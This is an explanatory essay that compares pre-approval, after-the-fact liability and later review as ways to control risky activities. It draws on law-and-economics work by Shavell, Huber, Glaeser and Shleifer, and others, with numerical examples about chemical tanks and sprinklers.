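# Approval before action or liability and review afterward: how to control risky action

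## What approval, liability and review each do

Ex ante approval, ex post liability and ex post review are three ways to control actions that may harm other people. Under ex ante approval, an actor needs a reviewer's permission before acting, as when a company must get a regulator's consent to sell a new drug. Under ex post liability, an actor must pay for harm after it happens, as when a careless driver compensates a pedestrian. Under ex post review, someone checks an action afterward and can punish, stop or reverse it. Researchers in law and economics, which studies how legal rules affect behaviour and cost, have compared these controls since the 1970s, mainly for accidents, pollution and dangerous products.

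A firm plans to store a toxic chemical in a large tank at the edge of a town. An environmental agency could require a permit, so that the tank stays empty until the agency has studied and approved the plans. Alternatively, the firm could fill the tank without asking anybody, and the neighbours could sue if the chemical leaked into their wells. An inspector could visit some months after the tank is filled, find a corroded valve and fine the firm, even if nothing has leaked. Or a court could order the firm to empty the tank and close the site. This is undoing, which means ending or reversing an action already taken. It prevents further leaks, but it does not clean the wells, and harm already suffered may remain.

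### Timing, trigger, decision-maker and sanction

These controls differ in when they apply, what triggers them, who decides and what the firm stands to lose. People debating regulation often merge these questions, most often by treating "after the action" as if it meant "after the harm". The inspector can fine the firm after it acts, even if no harm has occurred. The differences for the chemical tank are as follows.

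| Control | When it acts | What triggers it | Who decides | What the firm faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Before the firm fills the tank | The firm's application | Agency | Refusal, and a wait in any case |
| Suit | After a leak | Harm to a neighbour | Court, once the neighbour sues | Damages equal to the harm |
| Inspection | While the tank is in use | Unsafe conduct, leak or no leak | Agency inspector | A fine |
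| Closure order | While the tank is in use | Evident danger or past harm | Court or agency | Loss of the activity |

In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, the legal economist Shavell (1993) classified methods of enforcement in a similar way, by the type of sanction, the stage of intervention, and who intervenes. A later book chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003), keeps that outline and distinguishes three stages. The state can prevent an act, by fencing in a reservoir or by denying a company authority to run a nuclear plant. It can punish the act, by fining a hotel that operates without sprinklers whether or not a fire breaks out. Or it can wait and punish only harm, as tort law does by letting injured people sue for compensation. The permit for the tank is a way of preventing an act, and the inspector's fine is a way of punishing one. The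 closure order is harder to classify. Shavell lists the injunction, a court order to stop doing something, under both "before" and "after" acts, because it usually follows some dangerous conduct and prevents the rest of it.

How large a penalty must be depends on whether it punishes the act or the harm. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings the actor a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is undesirable. If the actor pays only when harm occurs, the threat deters only someone with assets of at least 500, because it takes a 10 percent chance of losing 500 to offset a gain of 50. If the state instead always imposes a penalty of 100 for the act itself, assets of 50 are enough. Much safety regulation relies on the same arithmetic. To make a firm buy fire extinguishers for $1,000, the state needs only a fine of slightly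 more than $1,000 that is sure to be imposed, however many people a fire might kill.

Punishing acts, however, requires somebody to watch for them. In *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (1977), the economist Donald Wittman described the problem as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. For the tank, the inputs are the thickness of the walls, the weekly valve check and the training of the night shift. The output is whether the tank leaks. Monitoring inputs costs money at every tank, including the great majority that will never leak, while monitoring outputs costs money mostly when something has gone wrong. In the 2003 chapter, Shavell suggests that courts' caseload would plausibly be at least a thousand times larger if they had to judge dangerous conduct in general, and not only conduct that ended in an accident. This is a guess, but most careless driving does end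 without a collision.

Inputs also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. An inspector can quickly see whether a hotel has sprinklers. The amount of wood the staff keep in the basement is harder to check because it changes from week to week, and regulators mostly leave such details alone.

Who should start proceedings depends largely on who can see the problem. Neighbours notice a bad smell or a fouled well without the state's help, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to come forward and testify. But they cannot see a corroded valve behind a firm's fence, and most could not judge its condition if they did. Shavell uses these two limits, access and expertise, to explain why the state inspects nuclear plants, drug factories and restaurant kitchens.

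### Why a safety standard is not the same as approval

A safety standard is a rule about how to carry on an activity, such as a required wall thickness or a weekly valve check. Standards and approval both usually come from agencies and are both called regulation, but an agency can enforce a standard by inspection after the activity starts. When approval is required, the activity can't start until the agency agrees, and the agency can refuse. A restaurant that must pass an inspection before it opens needs approval, while one that pays a penalty for failing to mark its exits is subject to a standard.

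*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) gives the fullest account of what follows from this difference. Huber, an engineer and lawyer who was a critic of approval, divided United States federal risk regulation into "standard setting", where a company carries on until an agency tells it to do better, and "screening", where the company must ask permission first. The main example of standard setting was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, and the main example of screening was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Cars were subject to standards and aircraft to screening.

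One consequence is that the regulator bears the burden of proof under a standard, while the applicant bears it under approval. In the benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court held that OSHA had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before it could impose its standard. The FDA, by contrast, can turn down a new food additive because the applicant has not proved it safe, without showing that it is dangerous. A chemical that nobody knows much about therefore stays in use under a standard but stays off the market under approval.

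Screening also makes the applicant pay for the tests. Huber points out that a maker that expects to earn $19 million from a pesticide will never submit it if testing costs $20 million, even if the pesticide is completely safe. Delay under screening postpones the applicant's revenue, whereas delay under a standard postpones the cost of complying, so a company may have good reason to litigate for years. Huber's wider thesis is that screening makes life more dangerous by shutting out safer new products. A short essay with a handful of examples can't establish that, but the procedural distinction between screening and standards does not depend on it.

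The best-known formal comparison, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), represents regulation as a required level of care, s, that parties must meet before engaging in their activity. As with approval, nobody may act without complying, but in the model checking compliance takes no time and the regulator never turns away a party that meets s. A footnote adds that imperfect enforcement would not essentially change the analysis. Results about "regulation" in this tradition therefore apply to a well-enforced standard, and one has to add delay and possible refusal before applying them to a permit.

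### The accident model

Approval, liability and review all address externalities, which are costs that an action imposes on people other than the decision-maker. For example, a firm saves money by buying a cheap valve, but its neighbours bear most of the added risk. Without such controls, the firm will tend to spend too little on safety.

To say how much is too little, economists use a simple model. Care is costly effort that lowers the chance of an accident, and x stands for the amount the firm spends on it. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though by less and less with each further dollar. If an accident happens, it causes harm h. The social objective is to make the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm as small as possible:

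x + p(x)h

The level of x that achieves this is first-best care. It satisfies the condition

1 = −p′(x)h

where p′(x) is the rate at which the chance of an accident changes with spending on care. The left side is the cost of one more dollar of care, and the right side is the expected harm which that dollar prevents. In words, the firm should keep adding precautions as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and stop when the two are equal.

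A numerical example in Shavell's paper sets p(x), the chance of an accident after spending x dollars on care, equal to e^(−0.1x), so each additional dollar cuts the remaining chance by roughly a tenth. Suppose a leak would cause $100,000 of harm. At $50 of care, expected harm is about $674, and one more dollar of care reduces it by about $64. At about $92 of care, the chance of a leak is one in 10,000 and expected harm is $10. Another dollar would then save only about a dollar, so $92 is first-best care. For a firm whose leak would cause only $10,000 of harm, the figure is about $69. In general, greater potential harm calls for more care, and first-best care still leaves some accidents because preventing the remaining ones would cost more than it saved.

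A firm chooses both how carefully to do a risky activity and its activity level, which is how often or on what scale to do it. A firm with twenty well-kept tanks may pose more danger than a firm with one neglected tank.

The two main liability rules are strict liability, under which injurers pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful, and negligence, under which they pay only if they took less care than the court requires. According to Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), negligence is the dominant rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. In the basic model, where injurers can pay for the harm and victims always sue, both rules lead to first-best care. A court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, but a court applying negligence must also work out first-best care and establish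 how much care the injurer took.

Negligence and strict liability also affect the activity level differently. Suppose, with the figures above, that each tank requires $92 of care and leaves $10 of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful firm pays $92 per tank and nothing for leaks, so it will add a tank that is worth $95 to it, even though the tank's full social cost is $102. Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay the full $102, so it doesn't add the tank. Shavell notes that courts could in principle treat excessive activity as negligence, but they would then have to determine the right number of tanks, which is difficult. An agency with approval power can limit the number directly by refusing the next tank, but it has the same difficulty knowing when to refuse.

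### What decides between liability and regulation

If liability led to socially optimal behaviour in every case, there would be little reason to inspect or license anything. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better control.

The first factor is who knows more about the risk. A firm usually knows more than the agency about its own soil, staff and equipment, and liability lets the firm decide how much care to take. Harm also gives the state information it lacked beforehand. The state may not know how dangerous it is to leave a particular live wire exposed, but it can charge for the injury if someone steps on it. Sometimes the state knows more. If it knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the users do not, the threat of later suits will not make the users careful. Shavell observes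 that even then the state could simply tell them, unless the information is too technical or too costly to convey.

The second determinant is ability to pay. A large leak could cause harm well above the firm's assets (y in the model). A party with too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause is judgment-proof, and the threat of damages beyond y has no further effect on it. The third determinant is q, the chance that victims sue after harm occurs. It may be low if the chemical causes illness only decades later, if the illness has many possible causes, or if the harm is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a suit worth the trouble. Low y and low q both weaken liability, but neither matters much where an agency controls conduct directly.

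Administrative cost, the last of the four, tends to favour liability because the legal system acts only after harm occurs. In the numerical example, an accident has a chance of about 0.0003, and Shavell supposes that handling one costs $200 on average, so the expected cost is a few cents per party. Few inspections are that cheap. But the cases that arise are expensive. A dictionary entry by Shavell (2008), also titled *Liability for Accidents*, reports estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

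From these four considerations, Shavell concluded that actual legal systems are broadly rational because they leave ordinary accidents to liability and regulate the health and environmental hazards whose harm is large and hard to trace. His conclusion seems plausible, but it rests on his interpretation of familiar examples rather than on measurement. He later described a similar exercise as "frankly conjectural", and in the 1983 model paper he acknowledged that interest groups also shape what gets regulated.

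The list leaves out two things that matter especially for approval. One is the loss caused by delay. A permit that arrives in three years is worth less than the same permit tomorrow, and the delay can hurt people other than the applicant. If the chemical in the tank disinfects drinking water, the town is waiting too. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) cites an average of twelve years from pre-clinical testing to FDA approval for drugs, and three to seven years for medical devices. Some of that time produces evidence about safety. A model that treats checking as instantaneous leaves out both the loss from waiting and the evidence gained.

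Shavell's model also omits the possibility of stopping an activity once it has begun. It contains a single choice of care, followed by an accident or no accident, but many risky activities continue for years and produce warning signs along the way. Henry and colleagues therefore treat withdrawal as a separate form of regulation, alongside liability and authorization. In their model, a firm tests an activity before introducing it, learning continues once the activity is under way, and withdrawal follows when enough bad news has accumulated. Shavell comes close to this idea in his remarks on injunctions, where he notes that courts learn from an activity that is still going on and may already have done harm. He does not weigh the cost of stopping (k in later sections) or the harm done before then. For the tank, both depend on where the chemical is when the order comes. If a valve is leaking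 slowly, the firm can pump out the tank in an afternoon, but if the chemical is already in a town's groundwater, closing the site does little for the town.

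## The case for liability after harm

Supporters of liability would let the chemical firm fill its tank without prior approval but make it pay if the tank leaked. Their main reason is that the firm usually knows more about the danger than a reviewer does. In the 1983 model paper, Shavell gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his backyard and hits the neighbour's garage. No agency could know much about the chance of that happening, but the man can see which way the tree leans, and having to pay for any damage gives him a reason to check.

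### Care under the threat of damages

Shavell's first proposition describes how well this threat works. After an accident, victims sue with probability q, and the firm pays either the harm h or, if h exceeds its assets y, everything it has. It therefore chooses x to minimise

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The firm adds care until

1 = −p′(x)·q·min(h, y)

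This is the condition for first-best care with q·min(h, y) in place of h, so the firm takes the care that would be first-best if an accident did only q·min(h, y) of harm.

If victims are certain to sue (q = 1) and the firm can pay in full (y is at least h), then q·min(h, y) equals h and care is first-best. If either condition fails, q·min(h, y) is less than h, and the firm takes only the care that would suit a smaller harm, which is too little. As long as victims sometimes sue, care rises with h until h reaches y. It then stops rising because the firm can't lose more than y.

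The table applies this result to the numerical example from the previous section, in which p(x) = e^(−0.1x). The last two columns use combinations of assets and q from Shavell's paper.

| Harm h | First-best care | Care if y = $80,000 and q = 90% | Care if y = $60,000 and q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $69 | $68 | $62 |
| $50,000 | $85 | $84 | $78 |
| $80,000 | $90 | $89 | $80 |
| $100,000 | $92 | $89 | $80 |

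Weakening liability slightly raises total cost only a little here. For a firm that could cause $100,000 of harm, the cost of care plus expected harm is about $102 at the first-best level of care and about $103 in the third column. In the last column it is $113, and an accident is more than three times as likely as at the first-best level.

A regulator who cannot tell the firms apart has to set one required level of care for all of them. If harms between $10,000 and $100,000 are equally common, the best level is $86.12. A firm that could cause only $10,000 of harm then spends $17 too much, and a firm that could cause $100,000 spends $6 too little. Shavell finds that liability does better than this standard when assets are $80,000 and q is 90 percent, or $70,000 and 65 percent, but worse when they are $60,000 and 50 percent.

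The argument is weaker where the regulator knows something that the firms don't. In Shavell's extension of the model to this case, firms take even less care under liability if they underestimate the part of the harm that only the regulator can see. Liability alone still does better than standards alone in his example, but the example's figures favour liability, because the part known only to the firms runs up to $90,000 and the part known only to the regulator up to $20,000.

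### Unlisted precautions, new technology and the activity level

Some precautions are hidden from both courts and agencies. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives the example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. A court applying negligence will probably leave this out of its definition of due care, because it cannot find out how often the driver looked. Under strict liability the driver pays for every collision, and so has a reason to look in the mirror whether or not a court can check.

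The same reasoning explains why supporters expect liability to keep working as technology changes. Suppose someone invents a better leak sensor. Under strict liability, a firm will buy the sensor as soon as it saves more in expected damages than it costs, and nobody has to rewrite a rule. Under negligence, the firm has a clear reason to buy it only once it expects courts to treat the sensor as part of due care. The claim that liability adapts by itself is therefore much stronger for strict liability than for negligence, the more common rule.

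Strict liability also restrains the activity level, as the example of the extra tank showed. To put this in symbols, let n be the number of times someone does a risky thing and B(n) the total benefit to that person, with care costing x each time. Under strict liability the actor maximises

B(n) − n[x + p(x)h]

which is also the social objective. Under negligence, a careful actor maximises only B(n) − nx. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains that among businesses the effect works through prices. If taxi firms are liable only for negligence, competition keeps fares down to the cost of running taxis carefully, and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover the expected injuries to pedestrians, and demand falls.

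This argument assumes that victims can do little to avoid the harm, as when a water main floods a basement. Pedestrians, by contrast, can reduce their risk by walking less. If drivers must compensate every careful pedestrian they injure, pedestrians have no reason to consider the risk of walking an extra mile. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the entire loss. This limitation matters little for the chemical tank, since the neighbours can't do much about a leak except move away.

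### The cost of checking

Liability costs money mainly when something goes wrong. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, works out how large the saving over regulation could be. In his example, a sprinkler system costs a restaurant $2,000 and lowers the long-run chance of a fire from 4 percent to 1 percent. A fire would do $100,000 of harm, so the system prevents $3,000 of expected harm and is worth installing. Checking whether a restaurant has one costs $500.

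Inspecting every restaurant costs $500 per restaurant. Under negligence, a restaurant without sprinklers faces expected damages of $4,000, so it spends the $2,000 to install them. Courts then check only the 1 percent of restaurants that still have a fire, at an expected cost of $5 per restaurant. Because checks are rare, each one can be thorough. Inspecting every restaurant is worthwhile only if a check costs less than $1,000, while the negligence rule is worthwhile until a check costs $100,000. Shavell uses this to explain why a court examines many more details of a fire than a fire code covers.

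The hundredfold saving depends on inspecting every restaurant. If inspectors could fine an offender $100,000, a 2 percent chance of inspection would make the sprinklers worth buying, and the cost would drop to $10 per restaurant. Negligence liability would still cost half as much. Shavell also assumes that a court and an inspector can check equally well and at the same cost, and he acknowledges that the accident may destroy the evidence. After a serious fire, it could be hard to tell whether the sprinklers ever worked.

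### Deciding what the law requires afterward

What the law requires can also be decided before or after people act. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a law a rule if its content is set in advance, like a speed limit, and a standard if its content is set only afterward, as when a court decides whether a driver's speed was reasonable. The safety standard s is a rule in this sense. Rules cost more to create, while standards cost more to apply and are harder for people to interpret when they are deciding what to do.

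Whether it is cheaper to write a rule in advance or decide cases after harm depends largely on how often the question comes up. Suppose an agency would spend $200,000 to work out how to store a chemical safely, and a court would spend $50,000 on the same question after an accident. If a thousand firms store the chemical and forty accidents reach court, deciding case by case costs up to $2 million, so the agency should write the rule. If only three laboratories use the chemical and there is a one-in-ten chance of a case, the expected cost of waiting is $5,000. When acts are rare and varied, most of the work of writing rules in advance goes into questions that never need an answer.

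This supports liability only in part, because a court can apply a detailed rule after an accident and an agency can decide permits under a vague test such as "reasonably safe". Kaplow also finds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily learn in advance what it requires, which favours rules for common acts.

### The argument against licensing the press

Writers on the press argued for punishment afterward long before economists did. In 1643, the English Parliament restored compulsory licensing of books. According to Bridwell Library's *Milton, Areopagitica*, church authorities then refused the poet John Milton a licence for an essay defending divorce. Milton responded in 1644 by publishing an unlicensed pamphlet against licensing.

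In *Areopagitica*, Milton urged Parliament not to require a licenser's approval before a book could be printed. He argued that anyone learned enough to judge books would find it unbearable to read bad manuscripts all day, so the job would go to people who were "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary". Even a good licenser would approve only what people already accepted, he thought, because new truths look stranger at first than many errors do. Licensing would also delay printing, since an author who thought of improvements while the book was at the press, perhaps a dozen times, would have to return to the licenser each time while the press stood idle. Milton also suspected that established booksellers had promoted the licensing order to gain power over their competitors.

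Milton wanted printers held responsible for what they printed. He praised an earlier order requiring every book to be registered with at least its printer's name, and for books that turned out to be harmful he recommended "the fire and the executioner". In the accident model, the register raises q because the authorities can use it to find out whom to pursue.

Press licensing ended in England in 1694, according to First Amendment Watch's *Prior Restraint*, but prosecution for seditious libel, meaning published attacks on the authorities, continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel* reproduces the passage in which the jurist William Blackstone defined liberty of the press in line with this arrangement. He wrote that it consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications" and does not protect a writer from punishment later. He argued that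 licensing makes one man's prejudices the test of every disputed question, whereas punishment follows a fair trial. The United States Supreme Court quoted Blackstone in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) and described preventing previous restraints as the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee of a free press.

Punishment after publication could still be severe. Blackstone explained that truth was no defence in a criminal prosecution for libel, and the penalties could be corporal. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *William Blackstone* notes that the king had long used such prosecutions to silence dissenters. The threat of a whipping may deter a writer as much as the expectation of being refused permission to publish. The law professor Scordato (1989) goes further and argues that the usual reasons for treating prior restraints as worse than later penalties are logically incoherent.

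Milton's points about reviewers apply well to other activities. A drug or a chemical plant can also wait years for approval from a reviewer who gains nothing by granting it. The encyclopedia entry *Prior Restraint and Censorship* observes that censors have a stake in finding things to suppress, and that they tend to suppress when in doubt if they must review everything before publication. An agency official who fears blame for a disaster has a similar reason to refuse when in doubt. Milton's complaint about revisions applies more strongly to software, which a firm may change every week, than it did to books. Established firms in any industry may also welcome a permit requirement that keeps competitors out.

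Other parts of the argument apply only to speech. A government has an interest in suppressing criticism of itself, but no comparable interest in preventing people from installing sprinklers. Publishing a reply can reduce the harm from a false pamphlet but not from a poisoned well. The law of Milton's and Blackstone's time could also threaten a penniless printer with bodily punishment, whereas civil damages can take no more than the defendant's assets.

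### Innovation without permission

The best-known modern version of the case is Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Thierer, a policy analyst, argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models without approval, unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will result. In his view, society can deal with most problems if they appear, through tort suits, consumer protection law and changes in social norms. He objects to policy built around worst cases because it also prevents the best cases, and nobody can identify in advance what those would have been. An essay published by the Foundation for Economic Education extends the idea of prior restraint from speech to conduct. But its definition includes any rule that threatens punishment for a future act, which removes Blackstone's distinction between needing a licence and facing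 a penalty.

Thierer's main example is the commercial internet, which grew in the United States without a licensing system. This is good evidence that an industry can grow quickly when nobody has to ask permission. It is weaker evidence for liability, because in 1996 Congress also shielded online platforms from most suits over what their users post, and Thierer counts that shield among the reasons for the internet's success. Anyone who wants to replace approval with liability has to accept lawsuits, including those under strict liability, which the economic argument depends on for much of its strength.

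Strict liability can also discourage useful innovation. A firm that develops a new water disinfectant pays for all the harm it causes but may collect only part of the benefit, since competitors copy the product and towns don't pay the firm the full value of their better health. It may then drop a product that would have done more good than harm. A negligence rule puts less of a burden on the firm, because it pays only if it was at fault, but courts must then judge fault.

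### Hindsight, error and delay

Courts decide whether someone was careful enough only after an accident, when the danger looks more obvious than it did before. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this hindsight bias in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and asked others, who knew that a flood had followed, whether the city had been negligent not to pay. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution, but a majority of the second thought the city had been negligent. A procedure meant to counter the bias made no significant difference. The experiment simulated a trial, so it can't show how often real courts make this mistake, but it suggests that telling jurors to ignore the outcome won't be enough.

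Shavell notes that fear of a mistaken verdict can lead people to take more than due care. In his basic example, moderate care costs 3 and leaves a 10 percent chance of an accident that does harm of 100, so the total social cost is 13. High care costs 6 and leaves an 8 percent chance, for a total of 14, so moderate care is better for society. Now suppose that courts wrongly condemn moderate care after four accidents in ten, but never condemn high care. Moderate care then costs the injurer 3 plus expected damages of 4, or 7 in all, while high care costs only 6, so the injurer chooses high care.

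Defenders of liability can reply that strict liability avoids this error because the court does not judge whether the injurer took enough care. The injurer compares 13 with 14 and chooses moderate care. This seems a good answer to the problem of hindsight about fault, but the court must still decide who caused the harm and how large it was. If it overstates the injurer's role or the size of the harm, strict liability will also produce too much care.

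The objection about delay is harder to answer. Defenders of liability point out that it influences a firm when the firm decides how much care to take, even if a trial comes decades later. That is true only if the firm expects to still exist by then and expects victims to trace the harm to it. Illnesses that develop slowly or can't be traced to their source lower q.

When victims don't always sue, courts could in principle compensate by raising damages. If victims sue only one time in four, making the firm pay four times the harm brings its expected payment back up to the full harm. But the firm needs enough assets to pay the larger sum. For a harm of $40,000, the court would have to award $160,000, and a firm with $80,000 could pay only half of that.

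## The case for approval before action

Supporters of approval argue that it can work where liability is weak, which is when a firm has few assets, is unlikely to be sued or doesn't know about the danger. For example, an agency can forbid a firm to fill a new tank until it fits a better valve, even if the firm couldn't pay for the damage from a leak, nobody could trace the leak, or nobody at the firm understands why the valve matters. The agency still has to notice firms that start without a permit, but a large new tank is easier to notice than a slow leak.

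Approval before action has an advantage when an accident can easily cost more than the owner has, as with hotel fires and collapsing dams, two of Shavell's examples. It also has an advantage when no payment can repair the harm. Damages for a fatal leak go to the victim's family, but an approval process that required a better valve might have prevented the death.

### One standard for many firms

The main weakness of this position is uniformity. A regulator that knows only how h varies across firms has to set the same standard s for all of them. Every firm then spends s and has the same chance of an accident, p(s), so the average cost of care plus expected harm is

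s + p(s)E(h)

where E(h) is the average of h across firms. This is the social objective from the accident model, x + p(x)h, with E(h) in place of h. The best standard satisfies 1 = −p′(s)E(h). If x\*(h) stands for the first-best care of a firm that would cause harm h, then

s\* = x\*(E(h))

According to Shavell's Proposition 2, the best uniform standard is the care that would be right for a firm posing the average harm. Firms that pose less than the average harm must take too much care, and firms that pose more may take too little. In the numerical example, the average harm is $55,000, so the standard is $86.12.

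Holding unlike firms to the same standard causes a modest loss in that example. Care plus expected harm averages about $1.50 more per firm than it would at first-best care. Under liability, the loss is about 11 cents if firms have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90 percent of the time, but about $4.80 if assets are $60,000 and victims sue half the time. The loss under the standard is $1.50 in both cases because it doesn't depend on firms' assets or how often victims sue. It would be smaller if the firms were more alike, and zero if they all posed the same harm.

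### When the regulator knows something the firms do not

Shavell's extension of the model divides harm into two parts, h = h₁ + h₂. Each firm knows its own h₁, which might depend on how close its tank is to a well. Only the regulator knows h₂, which is the same for every firm and might depend on how toxic the chemical is. Firms know only the possible values of h₂ and their probabilities.

Under liability, a firm takes care of x\*(q·E[min(h₁ + h₂, y)]), where the average is over the possible values of h₂. Its care therefore stays the same whatever the true h₂ is. The regulator can adjust the standard to the true value:

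s\*(h₂) = x\*(E(h₁) + h₂)

In Shavell's figures, the best standard is $84.12 when h₂ is zero, $86.12 when it is $10,000 and $87.80 when it is $20,000. Under liability, a firm with an h₁ of $10,000, assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued spends about $75 on care in all three cases, although first-best care is $69 when h₂ is zero and $80 when it is $20,000.

Liability still does better overall with these figures, but regulation does better if h₂ is far above what firms expect, as when an agency has learned that a supposedly harmless solvent causes cancer. If firms overestimate the danger instead, their mistake partly offsets a low q or low y, which weakens the case for regulation.

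When a chemical is new, there may be nobody who knows h₂, and the regulator then has nothing to base a standard on. Requiring approval can produce the missing information, because the applicant bears the burden of proof and has to pay for tests before anyone is exposed. This is a stronger argument for approval than Shavell's model provides, because the model takes each side's knowledge as given.

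### Penalties and the temptation to corrupt the court

The argument so far assumes that courts and agencies do their jobs honestly. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2001; journal version 2003), Glaeser and Shleifer consider what happens when a firm can subvert the law by bribing a judge, intimidating witnesses, or hiring lawyers who delay the case for years. In their model, a firm does this whenever the penalty exceeds the cost of subversion, so rules that rely on large penalties fail first.

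The restaurant from the previous section shows how large the penalty must be under each rule. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and lower the chance of a fire from 4 percent to 1 percent. If inspectors catch half the restaurants without sprinklers, a $4,000 fine is enough to make the owner install them. Under negligence, an owner without sprinklers pays only if there is a fire, a 4 percent chance, so the penalty must be at least $50,000. Under strict liability, it must be about $67,000, because the owner pays after a fire even with sprinklers, and installing them reduces the chance of paying by only three percentage points.

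| What it costs the owner to subvert the law | Controls that can get sprinklers installed |
|---|---|
| Less than $4,000 | None |
| $4,000 to $50,000 | Inspection and fines |
| $50,000 to $67,000 | Inspection and fines, or negligence |
| More than $67,000 | Inspection and fines, negligence, or strict liability |

In the weakest states (the top row), Glaeser and Shleifer recommend doing nothing, because restaurants would bribe inspectors instead of installing sprinklers. Even where inspection works, a uniform rule may require sprinklers in some restaurants that gain nothing from them, because the inspector can't tell which ones benefit. A sprinkler system that works prevents $3,000 of expected harm for $2,000, so requiring one everywhere is better than doing nothing only if more than two-thirds of restaurants benefit. The argument also holds only if inspectors catch violations more often than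 accidents happen, which is plausible for sprinklers but not for precautions that are hard to see.

Glaeser and Shleifer use the model to explain why the United States moved from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917. As firms grow, the penalties they face rise much faster than the cost of bribing a judge. A survey in 1832 found only 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1917, 278 firms had more than $20 million. Judges in this period often owed their posts to political machines, and in one Minneapolis corruption trial somebody offered the jury foreman $28,000 to quit. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40 percent received nothing.

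The low payments are weaker evidence than the bribes. Courts at the time did not hold an employer liable if the worker or a colleague had been careless, so even an honest judge would have awarded many families nothing. Glaeser and Shleifer see business influence behind such doctrines too, but that is harder to establish. They also acknowledge that firms had become large years or decades before the reforms.

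A more recent comparison is between the Czech and Polish stock markets in the 1990s. The Czech Republic left securities fraud largely to its courts, while Poland adopted strict rules and set up an independent commission to enforce them. The Czech market collapsed amid widespread fraud, and the Polish market grew rapidly. The two countries had similar incomes but differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. *Securing Property Rights* (Behrer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2021) compared American water quality before and after the Clean Water Act and found effects consistent with several predictions of a model that compares regulation with liability and with owners' rights to stop a polluter.

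This theory supports inspection and modest fines better than it supports permits. If an agency must grant a permit to any restaurant with sprinklers, the owner can save at most $2,000 by bribing the official. But if the official has discretion to refuse, the owner could lose the whole business, and the official can demand a share of it. Glaeser and Shleifer give the example of a Russian anti-monopoly commission, founded in 1992, that left the largest enterprises alone and listed small firms such as bakeries as potential monopolies. The owners of these firms often paid bribes to get off the list. Glaeser and Shleifer also cite a cross-country study in which countries that required more procedures to open a business had more corruption and no better social outcomes. This may be because corrupt governments invent more procedures, but it is still a reason to be cautious about requiring approval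 in countries with weak institutions.

### Galle and Logue on acting early

The law professor Galle's *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015) argues that scholars have underrated the drawbacks of waiting until harm occurs. Galle mainly discusses taxes and other prices charged in advance, which let an activity go ahead, but much of his reasoning also applies to permits. Logue's reply, *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016), argues that there is no general consensus in favour of later control, but accepts much of Galle's argument.

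Logue agrees that a tax on each unit sold, or an order to fit a safety device, can influence a firm that is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause. His remedy is compulsory insurance, which he acknowledges is itself a form of regulation in advance.

Galle also argues that people underestimate or ignore distant penalties, including the managers of large companies, who may expect to leave before a penalty arrives. Logue calls this a serious limitation and concedes that even a short-sighted executive would find it difficult to ignore a direct order. He also agrees that an ordinary driver or the owners of a small roadside hotel may know less about their risks than a regulator does. He still thinks later control can suit large, solvent manufacturers, which probably know their products better than the government does. But the people who make decisions at these companies are also the least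 likely to still be there when a penalty arrives. A company's superior knowledge does not help much if its managers have no reason to use it, so Galle's point about managers also seems to hold.

They disagree more sharply about politics. Galle expects large firms to lobby against a penalty after the harm but before they have to pay. If they expect the lobbying to work, the penalty does not change their behaviour. Logue's answer is a permanent scheme, such as workers' compensation, that pays automatically when a victim proves an injury. No legislature has to vote on the payment, and the people who stand to receive it form their own lobby. He adds that tort law has survived active lobbying by the firms it burdens.

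That is a good reply for routine injuries, but it is less convincing for a company whose collapse would hurt many other people. In the model of *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (2013), even a benevolent government rescues firms in distress if it can't commit in advance to letting them fail, and the prospect of rescue worsens incentives beforehand. A limit on how much a firm may borrow removes the government's reason to step in. Galle's political argument therefore holds best for penalties large enough to threaten a major firm.

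Galle's remaining argument answers the objection that early control treats unlike firms alike. With a little information, a regulator can sort firms into groups and set a different price for each. Logue reports that in Galle's simulation, using three prices caused a quarter of the loss that a single price did. The same idea works for standards. If the regulator in Shavell's example could divide the range of harm into thirds and set standards of about $78, $86 and $90, the average loss per firm would fall from $1.50 to about 30 cents.

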